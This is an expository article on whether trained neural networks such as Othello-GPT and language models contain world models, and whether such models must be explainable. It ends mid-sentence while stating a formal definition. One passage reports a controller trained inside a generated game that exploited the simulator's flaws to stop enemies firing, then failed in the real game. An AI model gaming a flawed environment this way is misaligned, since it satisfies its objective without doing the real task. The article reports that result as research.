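# Whether trained neural networks have world models, and whether a world model must be explainable

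## World models and trained networks

In research on artificial neural networks, a world model is an internal structure that represents the state of some part of the world and, in stronger senses of the term, how that state changes. Engineers deliberately build some systems around a world model. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, or only to act, form a model of whatever produced their training data, and about how anyone could tell.

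The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and co-authors trained in 2022 on 20 million games of Othello, written as lists of moves (E3, D3, C5 and so on). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white tiles on an eight-by-eight board, and closing off a line of the opponent's tiles turns them to the player's own colour. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the trained network produced legal next moves almost without fail, although nobody had given it any information about a board, the colours or taking turns. Whether a move is legal depends on the current colour of each tile, but the lists don't record colours. When Black plays E3 and turns the white tile on E4 black, the list gains only the entry E3. The network may keep something like a board inside it and update it after each move, or it may have learned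 regularities in the lists that pick out legal moves, without representing a board.

### How a network learns to predict

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers divide the input data into units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single moves in Othello-GPT. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes on the results. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. These change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

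Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer. Most language models use this design, in which layers also combine information from different positions in the sequence. Jacob Andreas (2024) explains in *Language Models as World Models* that such a network uses its final representation of the last token to assign a probability to every token that might come next.

The training objective is the quantity that training tries to lower or raise. For a next-token predictor, it is usually a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.61 for one hundredth. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the penalty, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over all the data. The simulator that generated the Othello games chose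 among legal moves without any strategy. If ten moves are legal, the network therefore gets the lowest average penalty by giving each a probability of about one tenth, and the objective contains no term for a board.

Programmers wrote the world models of early artificial intelligence by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example of SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that used a handmade model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them, and adds that such models could not cope with more realistic settings. Much ordinary software still uses handwritten models. Gary Marcus points out in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that a video game tracks a set of entities with their locations, properties and motions. Anyone can check this by reading the game's source code. Engineers who train a neural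 network choose its design, data and objective, but training sets its weights, which are unlabelled numbers. The engineers have to find out by experiment whether those numbers amount to a model.

### Three uses of the term

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report heated conversations in which it was not clear what people were arguing about. Some of the confusion arises because psychologists, engineers and interpretability researchers use “world model” to mean different things.

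The psychological use is the oldest. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind constructs "small-scale models" of reality. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) summarises his idea as the mind running these models faster than real time and using what they predict to guide its decisions. Craik's favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts that looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Craik describes prediction as translating an outside process into positions of gears, letting the gears move to new positions, and translating those back into the outside process (passages from his book reproduced in Farnam Street's *The Nature of Explanation*). The machine models the tides because it shares what he called their "relation-structure". It combines oscillations of various frequencies, and their sum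 rises and falls as the water does.

Later psychologists required a closer likeness than Craik did between a mental model and what it represents. In the theory that Johnson-Laird helped to found, a mental model is iconic, which means its structure corresponds as far as possible to the structure of the situation. The difference matters for networks because a list of activations does not look like anything, though Craik's standard does not require it to.

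Engineers use "world model" for a component that they build or train to simulate an environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided a game-playing agent into a vision part, a memory part and a controller. The vision part compresses each video frame into a short vector *z*. The memory part keeps a running summary *h* of what has happened so far and outputs a probability distribution over the next compressed frame, given the current frame, the current summary and the action *a* that the agent takes:

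*P*(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

*z* and *h* represent the state of the game, and the memory part supplies the transition, the rule for how one state leads to the next. The controller is a single linear formula that turns *z* and *h* into an action. For a car-racing game, the vision part had 4,348,547 weights, the memory part 422,368 and the controller 867. Only the controller had access to the score. The agent averaged 632 points with the vision part alone and 906 with the memory part added, above the 900 that the game's designers count as a solution.

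*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, also describes a second experiment. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a generated imitation of a shooting game, then moved it to the real one. The task was to dodge fireballs for at least 750 time steps on average, and the best controller averaged 1,092. The imitation could not accurately track the number of monsters, and in early trials the controller found ways of moving that stopped them from firing. With the imitation's randomness at its lowest setting, controllers survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the generated game. In the real game they survived for only 193, fewer than the 210 achieved by random play. A world model in the engineers' sense can evidently be quite wrong and still be called one, because the term refers to what the model is built to do.

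The same sense covers current video simulators. Google describes world models as systems that "can use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it", in an announcement quoted in The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025). Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through in real time. Its successor Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2026, adds sound and steerable human figures and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. World Labs does not take the word "understanding" at face value. Its *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) classes Genie 3 and one of its own products as renderers, which produce what a viewer would see, "not what is". For example, the buildings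 in a rendered aerial shot may look flawless but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

Interpretability researchers use "world model" in the disputed sense, for a representation that may arise inside a predictor although nobody designed one into it. Li and colleagues remark that "there is no mystery involved" when designers have specified the module that holds the model. They also note that a system like Ha and Schmidhuber's or the first Genie, taken as a single network, need not contain a world model in their own sense. A video generator therefore raises the same question as a language model does, which is whether anything inside it represents, for example, the street that appears on the screen.

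Andreas gives a reason to expect such representations. Most texts describe situations, and each sentence changes what is true in the situation. After "she gave it to him", for example, he has it and she does not. A network that tracked these changes would predict the next sentence better, and Andreas suggests that tracking them may be the only really reliable way to predict it. He also gives a reason for doubt. In 2020 researchers gave GPT-3, then a leading language model, a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects, "He has a top. He will". GPT-3 finished Penny's line with "get a top" and then wrote a line in which Janet says she will get Jack a top. The continuation stays on the subject and gives the next line to the right speaker, but it makes no sense. Later models do not make this mistake, though Andreas said in 2024 that similar mistakes were not hard to find.

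Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the general performance of language models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that a network trained to predict the next word learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and the people in it. She contrasts his view with that of researchers who attribute the same performance to "approximate retrieval" from an enormous memorised store. In a 2022 survey, specialists in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Understanding is a vaguer notion than having a world model, but researchers divide over the two in much the same way.

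### Maps, orreries and simulators

People who are willing to talk about representations inside predictors can still require very different things of a world model. Andreas treats having a model as a matter of degree. Using examples from the solar system, he grades models by which questions they can answer and how much work they leave to their users.

A map shows a fixed state. From a chart of the planets' sizes and distances, a reader can work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury, or how many Earths would fit into Jupiter's red spot, although nobody wrote those answers down beforehand. The chart doesn't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, does. The user turns the crank to move the planets forward and can look for the next eclipse or the next time the planets line up. But the orrery's maker has fixed the orbits in metal,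 so a user who wants to know what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places has to take it apart, calculate new orbits and rebuild it. A simulator calculates the motions from physical law for any starting arrangement the user specifies, including that one. It takes far more computation to run and more work to set up.

A map represents a state, and an orrery adds a transition for one particular arrangement. The simulator's transition rule also works for arrangements that have never existed.

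Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they generate ordinary text, and thought they moved up the scale when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. He was judging the models of 2024, and newer ones do far more intermediate work before they answer. When researchers edit a network's internal state so that it names Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as the head of Apple, what it represents about Google does not change to match. Andreas explained this by comparing the edit to tearing a piece out of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which does not make the rest of the map consistent with the change.

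Mitchell defines world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causal structure and can yield predictions. This definition requires more than a map. "Compressed" rules out a mere store of cases, and "simulatable" means that one can run the model forward, as one can with an orrery. The causal requirement is meant to exclude systems like the skin-cancer classifier she describes, which tended to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. The classifier had learned a correlation between rulers and malignant lesions in its training photographs, which helped it classify similar photographs but was not causal.

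Li and colleagues deliberately set a lower standard. They require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Finding the Othello board in a network's activations could therefore meet their standard without meeting Mitchell's. Some disputes over particular experiments come from this difference in definition, and could be settled without more data if each side said which sense it meant.

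Mitchell also raises a difficulty for the comparison with maps and orreries. These are tools, useful only to someone with the perception and intelligence to consult them, and a network has no such person inside it. If a network contains some kind of map, other parts of the network have to use it. A researcher who can read the map from outside has not yet shown that those parts use it.

### The look-up table

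Li and colleagues argue that predicting well is not enough to credit a system with a world model. They give an example from tic-tac-toe, in which a programmer could build a table of every possible sequence of moves and the board that results from each. A program that looked up its answers in this table would never make a mistake, but they consider it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

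Tic-tac-toe allows about 550,000 sequences of moves, counting unfinished games, but these lead to only 5,478 different positions. Suppose that X takes the centre, O a corner and X the opposite corner. If X makes the same two moves in the other order, the board comes out the same. In a system with an internal board, the part that stands for the board would be in the same state after either sequence. The program's table has two separate rows that happen to have the same entry, and nothing in how the program works connects them. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report that Craik's mental models have the same input-output relations as the things they simulate. The table also has the same input-output relations as the game, but it lacks the relation-structure, since no process inside it runs parallel to the game.

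Li and colleagues give two reasons for looking past accuracy. The first is that arguments in this field are mostly about how systems work. The second is that the crucial issue is often whether a system will also perform well on inputs unlike those in the test. The second reason applies only indirectly to tic-tac-toe, because the table already covers every possible game. The table falls short when the task changes. A program that keeps a board can also check whether X is one move from winning, or start from a position with a mark already in place, whereas the table needs new columns and rows. A defender of behavioural tests could reply that a wide enough range of questions would reveal the table without anyone inspecting the system's internals. That is true of any particular table, but somebody could always write a larger table that answers every question on a fixed list.

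Othello-GPT cannot be a look-up table of this sort. Othello has more than 24 million different sequences for its first ten moves, and a full game lasts about sixty moves, so 20 million training games cover only a tiny fraction of possible games. This does not show that the network has a model of the board, because it might instead rely on many narrow rules, each correct in limited circumstances, that together almost always produce a legal move.

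If correct predictions do not show that a network has a world model, researchers need to say what would. They might look for evidence that they can decode the state from the network's activations, that editing those activations changes its output in the way the supposed model implies, or that its errors have the pattern that a model would produce. The table also raises the question of whether a world model must be explainable. Anyone can read the table and see that it contains no working board, but nobody can read a trained network in that way. A network might predict well, even when conditions change, although nobody could explain how its activations represent the world. Some hold that such a network would have no world model, because a model is something that people can inspect and explain, while others hold that it would have one that nobody had yet managed to read.

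## The claim that a world model must be explainable

Someone who says that a network has no world model because nobody can explain it may mean one of three things. The constitutive version is that a world model must, by definition, include a structure that people can inspect and explain, so a network without one has no world model, however well it predicts. The evidential version is that a network might have a world model that nobody can explain, but nobody would have good reason to say so. The engineering version is only that people cannot safely rely on a model they cannot explain, which leaves open whether it is a world model and whether anyone could have good reason to call it one.

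All three versions of the claim start from the observation that nobody can explain how a large network does what it does, but they have different consequences. Suppose researchers worked out tomorrow how a network represents the positions of the planets. Supporters of the evidential version would say that the network had a model all along and that people now had grounds for believing so. On one reading of the constitutive version, the network had no model until the researchers succeeded. Supporters of the engineering version could have believed in the model from the start but refused to use it to steer a spacecraft until it was explained.

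The usual definitions of a world model do not require that people be able to read or explain it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell collects three definitions from the AI literature, which require an internal representation that simulates part of the world, preserves its causal structure, or captures its processes efficiently enough to support behaviour. The constitutive version of the claim adds a requirement to these definitions, so it needs a separate argument.

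### The structure that nobody can point to

In his 2025 essay, Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities in some slice of the world. He has in mind something like a video game's physics engine, which calculates how particular objects move. In a footnote he considers a less demanding definition from a DeepMind paper, under which a world model is any function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. He doubts that such functions would be enough for general intelligence, though he concedes that "state", read broadly enough, might cover any sort of model.

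Explanation enters when he argues that language models fail to meet the definition. He uses a scene from the children's book *Farmer Boy*, with a boy called Almanzo, a wallet, and a Mr Thompson who shouts and slaps his pockets. A human reader builds up a record of these people and events and adds to it as the story continues. In a language model, Marcus objects, nobody can point to the place that holds everything about Mr Thompson, or to the procedure that changes the record when the story adds something. He treats this as part of what it means to call the system a black box. As a constitutive argument, it would run as follows:

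1. A system has a world model only if someone can point to the structure inside it that represents the entities in question, and to the procedure that updates this structure.
2. Nobody can point to such a structure or procedure in a large language model.
3. Therefore, large language models have no world models.

Marcus may not hold the opening premise in this form. He complains at the start of the essay that language models fail to build "interpretable" models, but the word does not appear in his definition, and his examples suggest that it shouldn't be a condition. Following the psychologist Randy Gallistel, he says that ants have models. A foraging ant navigates by dead reckoning, keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled so that it can walk straight home. Marcus does not say which of the ant's neurons hold the total, and he evidently doesn't think he has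 to. He also says that readers of *Farmer Boy* have models, although nobody can identify what in a reader's brain represents Mr Thompson.

On a more charitable reading, a world model must have a certain structure, but nobody has to be able to point to it. Marcus most often uses the word "explicit" for what language models lack. An explicit model, such as a database, has a separate entry for each entity and a fixed routine for changing it. Whether a network contains anything organised this way doesn't depend on whether anyone has looked. Failure to find such entries is therefore evidence, but not proof, that there are none, and its strength depends on how thoroughly people have searched.

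Marcus thinks that researchers have had very limited success in finding world models in neural networks. He allows one solid result, the "alleged" board inside Othello-GPT. This exception is a problem for the constitutive version of the claim. Researchers did not alter the network's weights when they looked for the board, so if Othello-GPT has one now, it had one before anybody could point to it or explain it.

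Requiring explicit entries may also be too strict. The blogger Scott Alexander objects in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that people have world models only in the sense in which they have utility functions, the consistent numerical rankings of outcomes that economists attribute to them. He thinks people really have "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to the formal ideal when they work well. If he is right, people would fail the test too. Marcus has a partial answer, because he never claims that human models are complete or always accurate. But he does claim they contain records of individual things, and he cites the "object file" of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman, a mental record of one object and its properties. Alexander and Marcus therefore disagree about how the human mind is organised. Psychologists can investigate that without settling whether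 anyone can explain a neural network.

Marcus also argues from behaviour, mainly from illegal moves in chess. Another example is ChatGPT calling the American actor Harry Shearer British, although the correct information was easy to find. These arguments concern stability, which his definition requires, and they would count equally against a system whose internal workings anyone could understand.

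### Representation for people and representation inside a network

Another argument for the constitutive version comes from the philosophy of science. In *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), the philosopher Kieval sets out a sceptical argument about networks that scientists use to study some phenomenon. Scientists use a model to draw conclusions about the thing it stands for, which philosophers call surrogative inference. For example, an astronomer can predict the next eclipse by turning the crank of an orrery, but she has to know which ball stands for the moon. Some parts of a network, such as its individual weights, may not stand for anything. The sceptic concludes that nobody can use the network's structure for surrogative inference, and that the network therefore cannot represent the phenomenon.

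Requiring explainability is plausible for scientific models, since an astronomer cannot use an orrery sealed in a box. But the people who argue about Othello-GPT want to know whether one part of the network serves as a board for the other parts. Only the later layers use such a board, and they do so by multiplying its activations by their weights, which does not require an explanation of the board. It serves as a board if the resulting moves depend on it in the right way.

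In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede distinguishes two conceptions of representation and argues that researchers conflate them when they call networks "representations". The relational conception concerns whether a network stands in the right relation to some target outside it, and the functional conception concerns the role that something plays within a working system. Duede argues that trained networks do represent their targets in the relational sense, as highly idealised models. No real surface is frictionless, but a physicist's calculation that assumes a frictionless slope can still be about a real one. Kieval reports that the philosopher Sullivan made a related proposal in 2023, comparing networks to toy models and replying to the sceptics that their conception of representation was too inflexible.

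If an idealised model can represent its target even though many of its parts correspond to nothing, then meaningless weights do not prevent a network from representing something. This answers the sceptic's constitutive objection, but it gives much less support to the claim that a particular pattern of activations represents a particular fact. Duede holds that such specific claims are unwarranted because networks are opaque. His position is therefore incompatible with the constitutive version of the explainability claim, but it supports a form of the evidential version.

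### Who has to be able to explain it

The constitutive version must also specify who has to be able to explain the structure. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the best explanation of a network depends on which concepts the interpreter already has and finds easy to use. It also depends on the interpreter's purpose, because someone who wants to steer a network roughly needs less detail than someone who wants a guarantee about what it will do. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision.

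If having a world model depended on whether the model was explainable in this sense, the same network could have one relative to a specialist but not a beginner, or for the purpose of steering the network but not for giving a guarantee about it. Such a property would be a strange explanation of the network's behaviour, since the network produces the same output whoever is studying it.

If a defender of the claim appealed to an ideal inspector with unlimited time and patience, every network would pass the test, because such an inspector could follow any network's arithmetic one multiplication at a time. A look-up table for tic-tac-toe would pass too. To exclude the table, the defender would have to require an explanation short enough for a human to grasp, and the result would again depend on human memory and attention.

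A better revision of the claim would require that a simple description of the structure exist, whether or not anyone has found it. Li and colleagues require something similar, a simple map between a network's activations and the world. But simplicity in their sense is a mathematical property of the map, and a network could have such a map for years before anyone noticed. The revised claim therefore no longer requires that people be able to explain a world model.

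### Open weights and unknown algorithms

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can calculate every activation exactly, repeat the calculation, and change any number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such a person to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. They nevertheless maintain that researchers do not understand the network.

To locate what is missing, they use three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr described in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers which representations the system uses and the steps by which it transforms them. The implementation level covers the physical process that carries out those steps. Researchers know essentially everything about Othello-GPT at the implementation level, where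 it consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. They also know that it outputs a set of legal moves. Whether it does this by updating a representation of the board is a question at the algorithmic level, and a complete list of the weights is not enough to answer it.

Douglas Hofstadter's domino computer, from his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, shows how large this gap can be. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) describes it in detail. The dominoes are arranged in a network, and each one springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel along the rows, split, join and loop. The network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, the operator sets up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first one. If the network finds a divisor, the dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall; otherwise, those in a "prime stretch" fall.

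Suppose an observer asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. One correct answer is that none of its neighbours fell. But the same question then arises about the neighbours, and the observer can trace it back through the whole arrangement without learning much. The informative answer is that 641 is prime. An interpretability researcher with all of a network's weights is in a similar position. She can explain each activation by the ones before it, all the way back to the input, and still not discover that some group of them represents the colour of a square. People who say there is no mystery about neural networks are right about the implementation, but that does not make them right about the algorithm.

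Marr's levels also help in judging the most common objection to the explainability requirement, which is that brains are opaque too. Psychologists since Craik have credited people with small-scale models without identifying those models in neurons. This is a good objection to a demand to locate the model, but a weaker one to a demand for an algorithm. Dead reckoning is an algorithm, and an experimenter can test its predictions without knowing anything about an ant's neurons. If the ant relies only on a running total of its movements, and someone carries it two metres east before it starts for home, it should end up two metres east of its nest.

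Researchers can have a good account of the ant's algorithm while knowing little about its implementation, whereas they have a language model's complete implementation but know very little of its algorithm. A supporter of the evidential version can therefore accept that people rightly credit brains with models, and still ask for a network's algorithm before crediting the network with a model.

### How much explanation a warrant needs

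The evidential argument can be put like this:

1. People are entitled to credit a system with a world model only if they can explain how its internal states represent the world and produce its behaviour.
2. Nobody can give this explanation for a large network.
3. Therefore, nobody is entitled to credit a large network with a world model.

This conclusion is more modest than Marcus's conclusion about language models. It does not imply that the network lacks a world model, and being unable to explain a network is no better a reason to deny that it has one than to claim that it does.

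The argument depends on the claim that a warrant requires an explanation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) instead collect five conditions from the main philosophical theories of mental representation. An internal state should carry information about the world and help cause what the system does. The system should reason with it in ways familiar from everyday psychology. The state's structure should mirror that of what it represents, and the state should have come about through a selective process resembling evolution.

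The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that *p* only if the probability of *p*, given the state, is 1 under suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make *p* more probable. Neither account refers to an observer, nor do the other four conditions. The theories that Goldstein and Levinstein focus on explain representation through physical processes, which continue whether or not anyone can understand them.

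They argue that language models satisfy all five conditions. They cite research on how language models represent colours and directions to show that structure mirrors structure, and they identify training as the selective process. They illustrate the conditions on information and causal effect with Othello-GPT, where researchers trained probes to read the board from the activations, then edited the activations to see whether the predicted moves changed.

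Researchers still have to inspect the network, because without the probes and edits they would not know that it meets these conditions. But this inspection falls far short of a full explanation. Researchers can find out that a pattern of activations represents a black tile on E4, and that later layers use that pattern, without knowing how the network computed that E4 was black.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a shorter test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents some property if it satisfies three criteria:

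- **Information:** the pattern correlates with the property closely enough for a probe to predict the property from it.
- **Use:** the network performs its task worse when researchers remove this information from the activations.
- **Misrepresentation:** researchers can copy in activations from another input and make the network treat the current input as having the property when it does not.

Misrepresentation is one of the three criteria because a state that could never be wrong about something would not represent it. People can test all three by experiment without knowing the network's algorithm.

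Passing these tests shows that a network represents something, which is less than many people mean by a world model. A pattern that stands for the current colours of the tiles represents the state of the board, but further evidence is needed to show that the network also represents the rule for updating it. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have beliefs and desires, because having them would require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations.

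A sceptic could also object to their appeal to selection. As they acknowledge, training rewards plausible continuations of text and does not directly reward representing the truth. The sceptic could say that if training selected certain activations because they help predict text, then text is what they represent. One answer is Andreas's argument that a network predicts text better if it tracks the situation the text describes, since training would then select for tracking the situation as well. Experiments are needed to determine how far this holds for a given network.

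The evidential version is more defensible if the amount of explanation it requires depends on the claim. A probe and an edit may be enough to support the claim that Othello-GPT represents a tile as black. To claim that a network has a rule that would still work in circumstances unlike any in its training data, researchers need to know much more about how the network gets from one state to the next.

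### Relying on a device without a theory

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the fullest statement of the engineering version. It has this structure:

1. People can rely on a device beyond the cases they have tested only if they have a tractable theory of how it behaves, and tests have confirmed the theory.
2. No tractable theory of a large neural network is possible.
3. Therefore, people cannot rely on a large neural network beyond the cases they have tested.

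Worden defines a theory as something that predicts a device's output for any input. He holds that a theory deserves belief only if it contains much less information than the data it accounts for. Engineers can often find a simple theory of part of a complicated machine. A steam locomotive has many parts, but it almost never leaves the rails, so engineers assessing its safety do not have to consider how it would behave on open ground.

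Worden's counterexample is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table. Nobody knows where the entries came from. The program passes 120 tests, but Worden concludes only that it works for those 120 cases. The only theory of the program is the table itself, so any untested row might be wrong. People trust an ordinary calculator because its designers can prove that it works for every pair of numbers. The program resembles the tic-tac-toe table of Li and colleagues, but Worden uses it to argue that nobody should depend on such a device, not that it lacks a model.

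The 120 successes actually support more than he allows. Suppose that the table gives the wrong answer for a fraction *ε* of the multiplications that users will ask for, and that the testers draw their cases at random from the same pool. The chance of passing every test is then

(1 − *ε*)¹²⁰

If *ε* is 2.5 per cent or more, this chance is below 5 per cent. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the table is right at least 97 times out of 100, and the calculation requires no theory of how the program works. Worden considers a related argument in a footnote. He replies that nobody knows, before testing, how likely such a complex device is to multiply correctly, so no finite number of successes can make it nearly certain that it does. This is a fair objection if the device must never be wrong, but for many purposes a low enough error rate is sufficient.

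The calculation has important limits for AI systems. It does not apply if users ask different kinds of question from those in the test, or if someone deliberately looks for the bad rows. It also requires many more tests when a single failure would be a disaster. Showing in this way that a device fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. Worden's argument is strongest in these cases, where a good theory could rule out failures that no practical amount of testing would reveal.

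His own list of acceptable uses includes a self-driving taxi that is expected to be safer than human drivers and that nobody can sabotage. An operator would presumably estimate its safety from a driving record, not from a theory of the network. Worden answers that any argument for the taxi's safety has to be based on the whole system, including the controls around the network.

People also rely on one another without a tractable theory. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) remarks that a driving exam tests practical skills, and that the examiner and the public take it partly on faith that the new driver will do the right thing. An engineer could reply that examiners are human and have long experience of other human drivers, but much less experience of networks, which may fail in ways a human driver would not.

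Worden's claim that no tractable theory is possible has a weaker basis. He argues that a theory of a network would be a catalogue of billions of weights, and that nobody could use it to predict an output except by running the network. This describes a theory at the implementation level. The multiplication table also has a huge catalogue of entries, but if they are all correct, one line describes them: the entry for any two numbers is their product. A reader could check this description against the rows. The number of weights in a network does not show that it lacks a shorter description of this kind.

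Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that these regularities make a shorter description of the network possible. They add that a network might instead have memorised some of its answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. Even a good short description could leave out rare inputs on which the network fails. Worden could therefore drop the claim that a theory is impossible and still deny that interpretability research will soon provide guarantees.

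He proposes a separate world model that can veto the network's outputs. It would have to represent people and their mental states as well as the physical world, and programmers would have to write it in symbolic or conventional software so that they could prove things about it. He uses "world model" as engineers do, to mean a component that somebody designs. His argument supports making that component explainable, but gives no reason to deny that the network has a world model of its own.

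### Explanations with reach

Habaraduwa is more concerned with what happens when conditions change. He argues that networks often do badly on inputs unlike their training examples because they fit patterns in data without a good explanation. He relies on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that attributes the seasons to the goddess Demeter, and to a marriage contract between her daughter and Hades, is easy to vary because another god or contract would account for the seasons equally well. A precise scientific theory does not allow such substitutions, and Deutsch connects this with its reach, or its ability to apply far beyond the observations that prompted it. General relativity, for example, predicted black holes before anyone had observed one.

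Habaraduwa illustrates the contrast between prediction and explanation with the asteroid Ceres. The astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi observed it 22 times in 1801 before losing it in the sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss adjusted the six quantities in an equation until it fitted the observations, then used it to predict where Ceres would be. Habaraduwa counts this as prediction without explanation, unlike Kepler's account of planetary motion. Yet by Habaraduwa's own account, the equation came from Kepler's laws. Gauss could predict positions that nobody had observed because his equation had the right structure for an orbit. Fitting numbers to data can therefore produce predictions that reach beyond the data if the structure is right. Engineers do not build Kepler's laws into a network in advance, so the question is whether training can give it an equivalent structure.

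Habaraduwa writes that a network may lower its error without learning the representations people would expect, and that without an explanatory theory nobody can assume that its internal mechanisms are the ones people want. He does not discuss world models by name or claim that training never produces one. His argument supports the evidential version as a warning against assuming that a network has a world model, but researchers can still look for one by experiment.

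He also demands that the network provide an explanation. He complains that a trained model does not explain the phenomenon it predicts, and only gives people one more phenomenon to explain. This is different from demanding that people be able to explain the network. A meteorologist can explain why a storm formed although nobody can say how her brain stores the explanation. An orrery does not explain why the planets move, even though an engineer can explain every part of it.

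Gupta and Pruthi use the domino computer to argue that a system can have a world model without having an explanation. They define world models as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. A system with a perfect model of the dominoes could predict every fall without knowing that the pattern depends on whether 641 is prime. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between the fixed orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies. On the view Gupta and Pruthi take from Karl Popper, such a person does not understand the theory.

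Defenders of world models can reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi respond that if any abstraction can count as a state, defenders can answer every counterexample by adding one, and their theory amounts to saying that models capture understanding once someone has put it into the states. This is a reasonable complaint about states added after the fact, but it has less force if researchers specify the state beforehand. In a network that predicts the dominoes, they could look for activations that vary with whether the input is prime, then edit them to see whether the network changes its prediction for the divisor stretch. The experiment could fail, but if it succeeded, the network's world model would include a fact about numbers. This would not show that the network could explain anything.

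Gupta and Pruthi's argument does not support the explainability requirement. They argue that a world model is not enough for human-level understanding, but they do not deny that networks have world models or that an AI system might come to understand things in some other way. Marcus's ant presumably has a model of where its nest is without having an explanation of anything.

### Concepts that people might never grasp

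So far, calling a network unexplainable has meant only that nobody has explained it yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider whether some networks might remain unexplainable however long people studied them. A machine may use concepts that people don't currently understand, and people could learn some of these with effort and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it affects what the machine computes but people could never understand it.

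Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand most or all of what matters to how a machine behaves, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong form, humans can understand all of it, provided that the machine's implicit knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity and that they have plenty of time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. In the weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the complexity class, and they say they offer no argument that the principle is true. But they argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form, since it is unclear how researchers could make progress if they could not understand most of a network's concepts.

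They model the principle on the result in the theory of computation that any universal computer can simulate any other. Following Deutsch, they suggest that some intelligences may be universal explainers in a similar way. The comparison has an obvious gap, because a person with enough paper and time could simulate a network by working through its weights and might still understand as little as an observer who had followed every domino.

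If the strong principle is true, the constitutive version excludes nothing that the principle covers, because people could eventually explain every such model. The two sides would disagree in practice only if the principle is false. For example, a network might forecast the weather under new conditions better than any system people understand, using internal states that track the atmosphere in terms nobody can learn. Supporters of the constitutive version would have to say that this network has no world model. They would then need another name for whatever makes its forecasts accurate, and the dispute would become one about words.

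The evidential version raises a difficulty here because researchers train probes to predict properties they have already thought of, such as the colour of a square or the air pressure over Paris. If the network tracked the atmosphere through properties nobody had thought of, the probes might find very little, and researchers could easily conclude that it had no world model.

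## A formal definition and the limits it puts on interpretation

In the definition that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, a network contains a world model if certain functions agree with one another. They illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner that a neural network steers by camera. The definition involves five things:

- *W*, the world, is the living room with everything in it.
- *X*, the input, is the camera image.
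- *Z*, the internal state, is the list of activations at some layer in the middle of the network.
- *Y*, the output, is the set of commands to the motors.
- *M*, the model, is the robot's position on a floor plan.

An observation function α turns the state of the room into an image. The network's early layers compute a function *f*₁ from the image to the activations, and its later layers compute *f*₂ from the activations to the commands. Two more functions lead to *M*. The modelling function φ₁ goes directly from the room to the floor plan, as a person with a tape measure might, and the read-out *g* goes from the activations to the floor plan. *Z* contains the world model *M* if, for every state *w* of the world,

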